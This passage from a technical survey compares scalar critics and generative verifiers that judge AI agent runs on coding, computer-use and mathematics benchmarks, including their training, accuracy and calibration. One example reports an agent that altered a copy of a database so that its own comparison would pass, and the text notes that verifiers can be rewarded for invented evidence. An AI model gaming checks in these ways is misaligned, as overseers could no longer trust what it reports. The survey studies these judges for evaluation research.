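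Published labels often hide this similarity. *R2E-Gym* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 5,700 trajectories to answer YES or NO and normalised the probabilities in the same way, but described the output as a "scalar score value". *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) classifies the SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym verifiers as scalar, but also lists both among methods trained by next-token prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls its judge "generative", though the judge writes no analysis. It scores a step-by-step solution by reading the probability of a special no-error token after each step and multiplying these probabilities.

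A judge labeled "generative" therefore gets extra computation only if it writes something before the score, and the label doesn't indicate whether it does.

### LLM-as-a-Verifier

Kwok and colleagues used the expected score to build a judge that needs no training. The prompt contains the task, two trajectories and one criterion, and asks for an analysis followed by a score for each trajectory. The scale has 20 levels, written as letters so that each level is a single token. The verifier repeats the evaluation $K$ times for each of $C$ criteria. If $e_{c,k}$ is the expected score from evaluation $k$ under criterion $c$, the trajectory's final score is the mean of them all:

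$$\bar{e} = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} e_{c,k}.$$

For coding agents, the three criteria are whether the run meets all the requirements, whether the final output matches what the task asked for, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

The main tests used Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier. Kwok and colleagues measured how often a successful run scored higher than a failed run on the same task. This measure is a within-task AUROC, except in how it treats ties.

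| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest scale to 20 levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From the best single criterion to all three | 76.4% | 78.3% |

In one task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. The successful run waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The failed run interrupted the original query, altered a copy of the database to make it faster, and took its reference output from the copy. Gemini compared the two runs 100 times:

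| Score | Successful run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely level, 1 to 5 | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected score, 1 to 5 | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 1 to 20 | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If a coin toss settled the ties, the first method would be right about 56 times. The expected score does better, but it also ranks the failed run higher in many evaluations where the coarser scores would have been tied.

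To choose among many runs, the method first compares each run with two others, then compares all runs with the few that did best. This takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. In a test with 20 runs per task, a single run succeeded 52.64% of the time. Choosing a run by comparing all runs with five leading ones raised the success rate to 66.27% and took 6,609 comparisons, while comparing every pair raised it to 67.42% and took 13,111.

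On Terminal-Bench V2, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 83.1% of tasks with one run. Selecting among five runs raised this to 86.5%, a gain of about three tasks. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were one run from each of three models. Selecting among these reached 78.2%, compared with an average of 76.1% for the three models and 76.8% for the best one.

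Other researchers found smaller gains on SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) used the method to choose among three runs by the same agent. The success rate rose from 75.47% to 75.85% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 72.60% to 74.30% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 3.5 and 4.19 times the cost of a single run. A perfect judge would have reached 82.20% and 80.60%. The gain with MiniMax-M2.7 is smaller than the reported variation between repetitions, so it may be due to chance.

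Calculating the expected score requires token probabilities, which providers of some leading models do not release. Kwok and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5 write the analysis, then passed it to Gemini to get the probabilities. With a single evaluation, this combination ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own stated scores. With 16 evaluations, the difference shrank to 2.1 percentage points, partly because averaging several stated scores also breaks ties.

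Kwok and colleagues also scored prefixes of runs and proposed using the score to measure progress. The rank correlation between the score and the step number was 0.848 on successful runs and 0.769 on failed ones. Since scores tended to rise in both groups, a rising score is only weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Training a reasoning verifier on agent runs

Hu and Chong trained SWE-Critix, a reasoning verifier for coding agents, on a public collection of trajectories labelled using unit tests. The trajectories all came from one agent, which ran Qwen3-Coder-480B on the OpenHands platform. Hu and Chong removed trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no submitted patch. They then reserved a random fifth of the issues for testing and used the rest in three stages.

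The first stage produced written analyses. For each issue with both successful and failed runs, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, compared one of each. It summarised what the agent did in each run, classified the mistakes and explained what led to the outcome. Comparing runs on the same issue helps to isolate the decision that changed the outcome. In the calendar example, a successful run might have tested subtraction as well as addition, making the missing test in the failed run easy to spot. Hu and Chong then rewrote each comparison as an analysis of a single run, because the finished verifier would see only one.

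In the second stage, they fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, to reproduce these analyses and the correct verdicts. This stage used 10,390 trajectories, or 8.7% of the training data.

The third stage was reinforcement learning on the remaining trajectories, which had test results but no analyses. For each trajectory, the verifier wrote eight responses. A response earned +1 if its verdict matched the test result and −1 if it didn't. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the average for the eight responses, then makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If six of the eight verdicts are correct, the average is 0.5, so the correct responses are 0.5 above it and the incorrect ones 1.5 below. If all eight verdicts agree, the rewards are equal, so the comparison doesn't make any response more or less likely. A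 penalty also keeps the model close to its state after the second stage.

The reward depends only on the verdict, so an analysis with invented evidence earns the same reward as a careful one if both reach the correct verdict. Hu and Chong have not yet examined whether the analyses are sound.

The test set contained 43,445 trajectories, of which 28,741 were successful, so a program that always answers "success" would be right 66% of the time.

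| Judge | Accuracy | Recall for successes | Recall for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "success" | 66% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Original Qwen model | 57% | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| After fine-tuning | 66% | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 0.85 | 0.64 |

The original model output NO only 68 times and often gave no usable verdict, which explains why it did worse than the constant answer. Fine-tuning removed most of the bias towards "success". The fine-tuned model was still only as accurate as the constant answer, but unlike the constant answer it caught 62% of the failures. Reinforcement learning mainly made the verifier better at recognising successes and raised its recall for failures by only two points.

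The progress is easier to see in AUROC, which was 0.65 after fine-tuning and 0.75 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.50 for always giving the same answer. For a yes-or-no verdict, with ties counted as half, AUROC is the average of the recall on successful runs and the recall on failed runs.

The final verifier's accuracy varied across the three sources of test issues. On SWE-smith, it was 82%, compared with 66% for always answering "success". On R2E-Gym, it was 62%, while that answer would have scored 68%. The AUROC on R2E-Gym was 0.60, so the verifier still had some ability to separate successful runs from failed ones. Hu and Chong suggest that the weaker R2E-Gym result may be due to the smaller amount of data from that source.

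The experiment did not include a scalar critic trained on the same trajectories. It therefore shows that training improved this verifier, but not that written reasoning was better than a score computed in one pass.

### Verifiers that act in the environment

A judge that only reads a trajectory can miss evidence the agent never uncovered. In the calendar example, the agent never tried to subtract a year from 29 February. A reasoning verifier might suspect a problem from the code, but a verifier with access to the container could run the subtraction and see the crash.

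Training cannot give a fixed scoring pass evidence that is missing from the record. If two runs leave identical records but different hidden states, the judge has to give them the same score. If 70% of runs with a particular record succeed, the ideal score is 0.7, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A check that reveals the outcome could reduce this to 0. A scalar critic can use the check's output once someone adds it to the record, but it cannot choose and run the check unaided, whereas a generative verifier can write the command as part of its text output.

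*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) presents VAGEN, a generative verifier for agents that operate computers and phones through the screen. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary leaves out the agent's plans because they may be mistaken. If this evidence is unclear, VAGEN looks at earlier screenshots. If doubt remains, it runs shell commands or Python code, or operates the interface itself. This lets it check things a screenshot may not show, such as whether the file on disk changed after the agent clicked "Save". It stops as soon as it has enough evidence and gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence.

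Cui and colleagues tested VAGEN on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified. The runs came from two agents, one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a weaker one, UI-TARS-1.5-7B. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and human reviewers provided the labels for this comparison.

| Judge | Evidence | Accuracy, Claude runs | Accuracy, UI-TARS runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI | Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
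| FullTrajEval | Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| ProRe | Mainly new checks in the environment | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | Selected screenshots and new checks when needed | 92.9% | 93.4% |

Cui and colleagues tested how much VAGEN's checks contribute by removing some of its tools. They used the benchmark's own scripts as labels, which lowered all the figures. When VAGEN could not act in the environment, its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 78.5% on the Claude runs and from 85.0% to 79.2% on the UI-TARS runs. The scripts counted 22.4% of the UI-TARS runs as successes, so always answering "failure" would have been right 77.6% of the time. Without its checks, VAGEN did only 1.6 percentage points better than that. Operating the interface mattered more than running code. On the Claude runs, accuracy fell to 79.4% when VAGEN could not operate the interface, and to 82.0% when it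 lost only the shell and Python.

Using VAGEN's verdicts as a training reward also raised UI-TARS's success rate on the tasks from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% after training with ProRe's verdicts.

Cui and colleagues argue that such tasks are easier to verify than to solve. For example, checking that a book order exists takes fewer steps than finding and buying the book. They support the claim by comparing VAGEN's accuracy of 83.1% with the Claude agent's success rate of 55.9%, but these percentages measure different things, and a verifier that always answered "success" would be 55.9% accurate. The number of steps is better evidence, since VAGEN took 17.4 on average and the agent took 28.5.

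A verifier that acts can also change what it is supposed to examine. When Cui and colleagues ran several verifications in a row, they prohibited actions such as deleting files or changing settings so that they didn't have to restore the environment each time. This precaution would matter even more during an unfinished run, because the agent has to continue from the state the verifier leaves.

Tools can also help when there is no hidden state to inspect. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier that can run Python code while it reasons about a mathematical solution. A forward check follows each step from the problem to the answer, and a backward check starts from the answer and tests whether it meets all the conditions of the problem. For each check, the verifier makes a plan, carries it out and answers True or False. The score is based on the probability of True.

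The tool-using verifier was built on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. When it chose among 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem, 79.0% of its choices were correct. An ordinary reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge the same solutions, reached 72.4%. The best scalar critic that scored whole solutions reached 55.4%, despite having 70 billion parameters. On the easier GSM8K problems, a scalar critic that scored individual steps reached 95.4%, ahead of the verifier at 93.3%.

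The scalar critics in this comparison were existing models with different training data, so their results do not isolate the benefit of tools. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is better controlled, but the new verifier had both Python access and additional training, and either could explain its 6.6-point advantage.

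## Which kind is more accurate when both judge the same runs

Most of the gains described so far come from comparing one judge with no judge. Researchers have to test a scalar critic and a generative verifier on the same runs to find out which kind is more accurate. Ideally, both judges also share a base model and training data, because otherwise a verifier may be more accurate due to better training. Few experiments on agent runs meet all these conditions.

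### The Nebius experiment on coding agents

*Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, published by the cloud company Nebius in 2025, compares reasoning verifiers with a regression critic. Like the critic by Zainullina and colleagues, the regression critic estimates the value of the agent's last action in one pass. In the test, the agent attempted 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times each.

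The verifiers were all versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Each verifier read the whole run, wrote about 600 tokens of reasoning on average, and answered GOOD or BAD. It judged every run ten times, and the run's score was the share of GOOD verdicts.

Nebius first used the model without further training and prompted it to answer BAD whenever it had a reason for doubt, since accepting one failed run among ten can lead to the wrong choice. The model still accepted too many failures, which gave it high recall for successes but low precision. At most cut-offs, the regression critic had a better combination of precision and recall. Hu and Chong's verifier also accepted too many failures before training. According to Nebius, this happens because agents' runs generally look plausible, and a prompt cannot list every reason why a patch might fail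 hidden tests.

Nebius then trained the model by reinforcement learning on runs from other tasks, rewarding correct verdicts. Failed runs heavily outnumbered successful ones, and the model soon answered BAD every time, regardless of the conclusion in its reasoning. Training on equal numbers of successes and failures prevented this, but the resulting verifier had about the same precision and recall as the untrained one. Nebius therefore trained two more versions with a penalty for accepting failed runs. One had a better trade-off between precision and recall than the regression critic.

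The results were different when the judges had to choose the best of several runs. The untrained verifier, with high recall and low precision, did about as well as a trained verifier with high precision and low recall. Both clearly beat the regression critic when there were many runs to choose from, even though the critic had better precision and recall. A trained verifier between the two extremes did best, and the verifier trained on equal numbers without a penalty did worst.

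A strict verifier and a lenient one can get similar results because each helps on different tasks. Suppose only one of ten runs succeeded. The strict verifier may reject all ten, so the choice among them is random, while the lenient one gives the successful run 0.7 and the others at most 0.5. On another task, the lenient verifier may give 0.9 to several failed runs, while the strict one accepts only a run that succeeded. Nebius found examples of both cases.

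The regression critic's weaker selection probably has a related cause. A critic can get good precision and recall, like a good pooled AUROC, by recognising easy tasks, but this doesn't help it choose among runs of the same task.

In one published case, two verifiers reached opposite verdicts on the same run. The agent was fixing a bug in Sphinx, a documentation generator, which listed every function in a module even when the module declared that none were public. The agent's patch passed the hidden tests. The strict verifier scored the run zero and, in the published analysis, objected that the new check also applied to classes. The lenient verifier correctly answered GOOD, but its reason was weak because it relied on the agent's statement that the fix worked, even though it had noted that the logs never showed the corrected output.

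Verifiers that write no reasoning also rely on what the agent says. *R2E-Gym* tested how much the final patch affected its YES/NO verifier and found that it depended heavily on other parts of the record, such as the agent's stated thoughts. On a failed attempt to repair SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library, the verifier focused on these thoughts and wrongly predicted success.

Nebius also examined failed runs that a strict verifier had scored highly. In one, the agent changed the parameters of a function in Django, a web framework, and its own test passed, but the agent had missed a wrapper in another file that needed the same change. The wrapper didn't appear anywhere in the record of the run, so neither kind of judge could have found the mistake by reading it. A verifier could reject every run in which the agent didn't search the whole repository, but Nebius expected this rule to reject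 most successful runs too.

### What 50 tasks can settle

With 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points. If two judges each choose one run per task, their scores differ only on tasks where one picks a success and the other a failure. If there are five such tasks and the same judge picks the success in all of them, it leads by 10 points, but two equally good judges would produce a result this lopsided with probability $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6%. With six out of six, the probability is about 3%. A lead below 12 points therefore cannot be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Averaging over many random subsets of the ten runs makes the curves smoother but doesn't add any tasks.

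Nebius also compared four verifiers with only one regression critic and identified the best verifier on the same 50 tasks, which favours the verifiers. They had another advantage because they gave ten verdicts per run, while the critic gave one score. Selection improved with more verdicts and levelled off at about 20.

The experiment gives some evidence that training can make a reasoning verifier competitive with a regression critic. It cannot establish how large any advantage for the verifier is, or whether the written reasoning causes it.

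### A closer comparison in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can measure the probability of success that both kinds of judge try to predict. A partial solution is only text, so a model can continue it many times from the same point. Doing the same with a coding agent is rarely practical. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated continuations to compare scalar and generative critics for a single solver, Qwen3-8B-Base.

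The test set was 14,190 partial solutions, cut from one solution to each of 1,024 problems. The solver continued each partial solution 16 times, and the share of correct answers served as the true probability of success. A critic's error is the mean squared difference between its score and this share. With 16 continuations, sampling noise adds at most 0.25 / 16, or about 0.016, to the error of either kind of critic.

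The scalar critic has the usual linear output layer. The generative critic writes about 300 tokens of analysis and then an integer from 0 to 10, which Shan and colleagues divide by 10. If $r$ is the outcome of a training run and $\hat v$ the critic's score, the reward for the critic is

$$R = 1 - (r - \hat v)^2.$$

Both kinds of critic therefore learn to minimise squared error. Shan and colleagues trained critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated the training ten times at each size with different random seeds.

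The scalar critics' average error barely changed with model size, and their results varied sharply between seeds. The generative critics had a lower average error at every size, their error fell as the models grew, and their results varied less between seeds. Tuning doesn't explain this advantage, because Shan and colleagues searched over five learning rates and two training lengths for the scalar critics at each size but used the same settings for all the generative critics.

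They also tested how well the critics choose what the solver should write next. For each of 1,024 problems, they generated eight candidate passages and estimated the value of each from 32 continuations. The table shows how often a critic gave its highest score to the candidate with the highest estimated value.

| Candidates | Random choice | Scalar critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
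| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The generative critic was 21 to 24 percentage points better than a random choice, and the scalar critic 8 to 14. The gap between the critics was 10.7 points with two candidates, 10.4 with four and 12.8 with eight. Shan and colleagues emphasise that the gap grows with the number of candidates, but the growth is modest. The measure counts a choice as wrong even when the chosen candidate is almost as good as the best one.

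The generative critic's better estimates brought a smaller benefit when Shan and colleagues used the critics to train the solver. The solver averaged 51.9% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with the generative critic, compared with 50.4%, 51.2% and 50.9% in three runs with a scalar critic. The generative critic had only one run, so its 0.7-point lead over the best scalar run is uncertain.

### The argument from computing power

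Shan and colleagues argue that the scalar critic is limited partly by what a single pass can compute. Their argument uses two classes of problems from complexity theory. $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that may grow with the input.

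A computer can easily find the final output of a long list of logic gates, each taking its inputs from earlier gates, by working through the list in order. Nobody knows how to do this for every list using a circuit with a fixed number of layers. The problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{P}$, so if fixed-depth circuits could solve it, $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{P}$ would be equal. Most researchers doubt that they are, but nobody has disproved it.

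The argument has four steps:

1. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers. If its numbers have limited precision, everything it can compute in one pass lies in $\mathsf{TC}^0$.
2. An earlier proof by Feng and Zhong constructs decision tasks in which finding the value of a state is as hard as the hardest problems in $\mathsf{P}$.
3. If $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{P}$ differ, no scalar critic can compute these values correctly for inputs of every length. Making the model larger doesn't remove this limit.
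4. A model that writes out its reasoning makes a further pass for every token. If the reasoning may grow with the input, as any fixed power of its length, such models can solve exactly the problems in $\mathsf{P}$.

A 36-layer network that scores a run in one pass applies 36 layers in sequence. If it writes 300 tokens of reasoning first, the sequence can be about 10,800 layers long.

However, the proof covers only the worst case. It shows that a single pass can't compute the values for some tasks, but a single pass may still be able to compute the chance that a language model finishes a mathematics problem. A critic also doesn't need exact values. The true probability is an average over all possible continuations, which neither kind of critic computes in full, and a rough estimate may need far less computation.

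Another difficulty is that the theory requires reasoning that can grow with the input, while practical limits keep it short, as Shan and colleagues acknowledge. Their critic could write at most 1,024 tokens. With that cap, the total number of layers it can apply in sequence is still fixed, so it has the same theoretical limit as the scalar critic. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a difference between the two critics, though it makes it plausible that more sequential steps help.

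Larger scalar critics did no better in the experiments, which fits the argument, but the variation between seeds fits it less well. If the network's computing power set the limit, repeated training should reach about the same error each time. When some seeds do much better than others, the network can represent better solutions that training often fails to find. Scalar critics for coding agents also don't always stop improving with size. Zainullina and colleagues' 70B critic led to more solved issues than their 8B critic, although they had chosen the training settings for the 70B one.

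### Hints, borrowed reasoning and extra computation

The generative critics in Shan and colleagues' experiment had help that the scalar critics lacked. Their prompt described the solver as an 8B model with an average success rate of 0.29 and included an instruction to infer the solver's ability from its partial solution. Their training also began with imitating reasoning written by GPT-5. The table gives the errors with and without the hints about the solver.

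| Critic | Error with hints | Error without hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, prompted | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitating GPT-5's reasoning | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| The same critic after reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 is much stronger than the solver, but it had too little information about the solver to judge its chances of success well. The untrained Qwen model did worse than always answering 0.5, which gives a squared error of at most 0.25.

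In a separate comparison, the scalar critic's error was 0.0666 and the generative critic's was 0.0531. That comparison used the same measure as the table and problems from the same source, so the figures should be roughly comparable, although the table gives the generative critic with hints a slightly different error of 0.051. If the figures are comparable, the generative critic is more accurate than the scalar critic even without hints, with an error of 0.058 against 0.0666. The hints would then account for a little under half of the lead it has with them.

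Imitating GPT-5's reasoning contributed less. When Shan and colleagues skipped the imitation stage but kept the hints, the error after reinforcement learning was 0.056. The imitation stage mainly helped by keeping the reasoning length stable. No reported training run left out both the hints and the imitation stage. If the two effects simply added up, the error without either would be about 0.063, and most of the lead over the scalar critic would be gone.

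The effect of extra computation is harder to separate from the effect of reasoning, but comparing critics of different sizes provides a partial check. The 14B scalar critic has more than 20 times as many parameters as the 0.6B one, but its error was about the same, so more computation within a single pass didn't help in this experiment. A stricter test would give scalar critics as much computation as generative verifiers, for example by averaging the scores of several critics.

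### Better-matched tests on agent runs

The closest comparison on coding agents is in *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trained two verifiers from the same base model on the same 5,000 successful and 13,000 failed runs. Neither verifier wrote any reasoning. One had a scoring layer, and the other answered yes or no, with the probability of "yes" as its score.

The two verifiers performed similarly when they chose among a few runs on SWE-bench Verified. As the number of runs grew, the yes/no version kept improving after the scalar version had stopped. An 8B agent succeeded on 42.2% of tasks with a single run. With 16 runs per task, its success rate was 46.8% when the scalar version chose and 49.6% when the yes/no version did. The yes/no version was also ahead with a larger agent and verifier.

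This difference cannot come from extra computation, since both verifiers produce their score in one pass with nearly the same formula. Tao and colleagues suggest that answering in words makes better use of what the model learned from training to predict text. The lead of 2.8 points is 14 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Equally good verifiers would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time if their choices had different outcomes on 40 tasks, split 27 to 13, and about 9% of the time if the outcomes differed on 60 tasks, split 37 to 23.

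Tao and colleagues also tested two existing verifiers on the same runs. The single-token verifier from *R2E-Gym*, with 14 billion parameters, reached 47.0%, and a scalar critic from OpenHands, with 32 billion, reached 44.0%. The OpenHands critic became less accurate as the number of runs increased, which Tao and colleagues attribute to its scalar design. But their own scalar verifier levelled off without getting worse, and at 46.8% it nearly matched the *R2E-Gym* verifier despite being a smaller model. Training data and its similarity to the judged agent's runs seem to matter at least as much as the output layer.

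A verifier that writes out its checks had a much larger lead in *SWE-World* (2026). Choosing among eight runs on SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same runs, the *R2E-Gym* verifier, which writes no analysis, reached 59.4%, and a scalar verifier from OpenHands reached 59.6%. These results support the view that any large benefit comes from the written analysis, but the three verifiers also had different training.

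### Results that favour a score without reasoning

A number computed without writing can also beat a generative judge. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, score an agent's actions by comparing the agent's model with an earlier version of itself, from before reinforcement learning. For a token $a$ written after the text $s$, the score is proportional to

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

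where $\pi$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the earlier one. If training raised a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the logarithm is 0.69. If it lowered the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, the logarithm is −0.69. A run scores well when the agent mostly took actions that training had made more likely. Oh and colleagues prove that, for an ideally trained model, this quantity measures how much better an action is than the model's average action in the same situation.

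Across several benchmarks for tool-using agents, Oh and colleagues' method predicted success with a higher AUROC than trained reward models and a proprietary language model prompted to act as a judge. That judge had no training for the task, and the researchers also gave their method an advantage by choosing the best way to combine the token scores for each task. The method requires the probabilities from both versions of the agent's model, so outsiders cannot apply it to agents whose developers keep those probabilities private.

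*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared 14 "decision models" with four generative judges. A decision model reads a text and a question and returns a probability in one pass, without writing anything. The comparison included 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, the expert-labeled set described earlier, 32% of which succeeded. All the judges received the same text record of each run, with long passages cut short and no screenshots.

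| Judge | Reasoning before the answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 0.933 |
| pplx-decider 1.2, the best decision model | No | 0.921 |
| GPT-5.6 | Yes | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6 | No | 0.907 |
| Median of the 14 decision models | No | 0.888 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 0.874 |

The best decision model was clearly better than Haiku and statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.6 with reasoning and from Opus. Its score is probably slightly inflated because it was the best of 14 on only 292 runs, but three decision models had a higher AUROC than GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's AUROC by only 0.011. Single-pass judges also improved with size here, unlike in Shan and colleagues' experiment. A 4.5B version of the best decision model reached 0.870, compared with 0.921 for the 27B version.

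Reasoning made much more difference outside agent tasks. Subramanian compared models of the same size and family on choosing the better of two written answers. On JudgeBench, where one answer is factually or logically wrong, the decision model Kev-4B was right 68.3% of the time when it answered a checklist of questions about each answer. The generative judge Qwen3.5-4B was right 65.6% of the time without reasoning and 84.0% with it. On LLMBar, which tests whether answers follow instructions, the difference between Kev-4B with the checklist and Qwen3.5-4B with reasoning was too small to rule out chance.

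A judge can use reasoning done by another model. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 work out a short reference answer for each JudgeBench question and asked the decision models whether each proposed answer agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 then scored 90.3% to 93.4%, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning (93.1%). The decision models had struggled to work out the correct answer, but they could recognise it well once they had it. References are harder to use for judging coding agents, because two correct patches can look very different.

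## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

Deferral needs a score that matches the chance of success, but a judge can rank runs well without providing one. Whether a judge's scores match that chance depends partly on its training. Scalar critics and single-token verifiers usually learn from squared error or cross-entropy, and both losses are lowest when the score equals the true probability. Reasoning verifiers often learn from a reward for correct verdicts, and matching the true probability does not generally maximize that reward.

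### What a reward for correct verdicts teaches

Suppose that runs with a certain record succeed with probability $p$, and that a reasoning verifier answers "success" in a fraction $q$ of its attempts to judge them. If a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

$$R(q) = qp + (1-q)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,q.$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best $q$ is 1 when $p$ is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. With $p = 0.7$, a verifier that always answers "success" earns 0.7 on average, while one that answers "success" 70% of the time earns 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Training therefore pushes the vote share towards 1, although the accurate score is 0.7.

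With a Brier reward, the verifier instead writes a number $s$ and earns $1 - (Y - s)^2$. Its average reward is highest at $s = p$, where the expected Brier score is lowest. Shan and colleagues used this reward for their mathematical critic. Hathidara used a reward with a Brier term to train an agent to state its own chance of success, which lowered its ECE by 0.30. The verifier must be able to write numbers between 0 and 1. If it can write only 0 or 1, it earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so it again has an incentive to be certain.

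Rewards for verdicts can also treat the two kinds of mistake differently. Let $r_{TP}$ be the reward for accepting a success, $r_{TN}$ for rejecting a failure, $r_{FP}$ for accepting a failure and $r_{FN}$ for rejecting a success. Answering "success" earns $p\,r_{TP} + (1-p)\,r_{FP}$ on average, and answering "failure" earns $p\,r_{FN} + (1-p)\,r_{TN}$. The first amount is larger when

$$p > \frac{r_{TN} - r_{FP}}{(r_{TN} - r_{FP}) + (r_{TP} - r_{FN})}.$$

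Nebius trained its reasoning verifiers with three sets of rewards. The last column gives the threshold that follows from the formula.

| Scheme | Accept a success | Reject a failure | Accept a failure | Reject a success | "Success" pays when $p$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Precision | 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.65 |
| More precision | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.80 |

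The second threshold, for example, is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.8). The reward is linear in $q$ under all three schemes, so they change where the verifier switches from "failure" to "success" without training it to give scores that reflect uncertainty. The +1 and −1 rewards that Hu and Chong used give a threshold of 0.5, the same as the balanced scheme.

These thresholds apply to the mixture of runs in training. Nebius balanced its data to contain as many successes as failures, at least for the first scheme, but most of the agent's runs had failed. If a share $a$ of the training runs succeeded and a share $b$ succeed in use, and if successes and failures otherwise look the same in both settings, the odds change by a constant factor:

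$$\frac{p_{\text{use}}}{1-p_{\text{use}}} = \frac{p_{\text{train}}}{1-p_{\text{train}}} \times \frac{b/(1-b)}{a/(1-a)}.$$

With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.25$, the factor is 1/3, so the three thresholds correspond to real success chances of 0.25, 0.38 and 0.57. A verifier with balanced rewards would accept many runs that probably failed.

### What a vote share measures

Verdicts on the same run still vary after training because each written analysis can cover different details. The vote share estimates the probability that the verifier outputs "success", and how this relates to the probability that the run succeeded depends on the threshold.

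A simple model makes the relation visible. Assume that each analysis leads the verifier to an estimate of $p$ with a random, normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.1, and that it answers "success" when the estimate exceeds the threshold. The expected vote shares are:

| True chance of success | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
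| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The vote share rises with the true chance in every column, so it can help to choose among runs. But it is a poor estimate of that chance, since a run with a 70% chance gets 0.98 from the first verifier and 0.16 from the third. With only ten votes, the first verifier would give most runs with a true chance of 0.8 or 0.9 the same perfect score, and no later adjustment of the scores could separate them. Real errors need not follow this pattern, but the model is consistent with the Sphinx case, where the strict verifier gave a successful run a score of zero.

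### SWE-RM

A single-token verifier avoids this problem in principle, since it learns from cross-entropy on the word YES or NO. Shum and colleagues trained one such verifier, SWE-RM, on about 100,000 runs by coding agents. It has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any token. To test it, Shum and colleagues had agents attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 32 times. The table shows how SWE-RM and two earlier single-token verifiers scored the 16,000 runs by the strongest agent, Qwen3-Coder-Max. DeepSWE's verifier is an improved version of the one from *R2E-Gym*.

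| Verifier | AUROC | ECE | Success rate, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

SWE-RM's ECE was a third of DeepSWE's and a sixth of SWE-Gym's, although the three AUROCs lay within 0.03 of each other. The same loss can therefore produce very different calibration. The last column also shows that a pooled AUROC is a poor guide to how well a verifier chooses among runs. Choosing with either older verifier gave a lower success rate than the 67.0% for a single run by this agent. Long records may have put the older verifiers at a disadvantage, since SWE-Gym's reads at most 32,000 tokens, and only 12.5% of runs in another test by Shum and colleagues fitted within that limit.

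Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of successes to failures in the training data while keeping the amount of data constant, and found that the ratio had a large effect on calibration. The fourth column below is the difference between the agent's success rate of 67% and the share of successes in the training data. A judge that had learned only that share would have this error.

| Successes to failures | AUROC | ECE | Gap between success rates | Success rate, best of 32 |
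|---|---|---|---|---|
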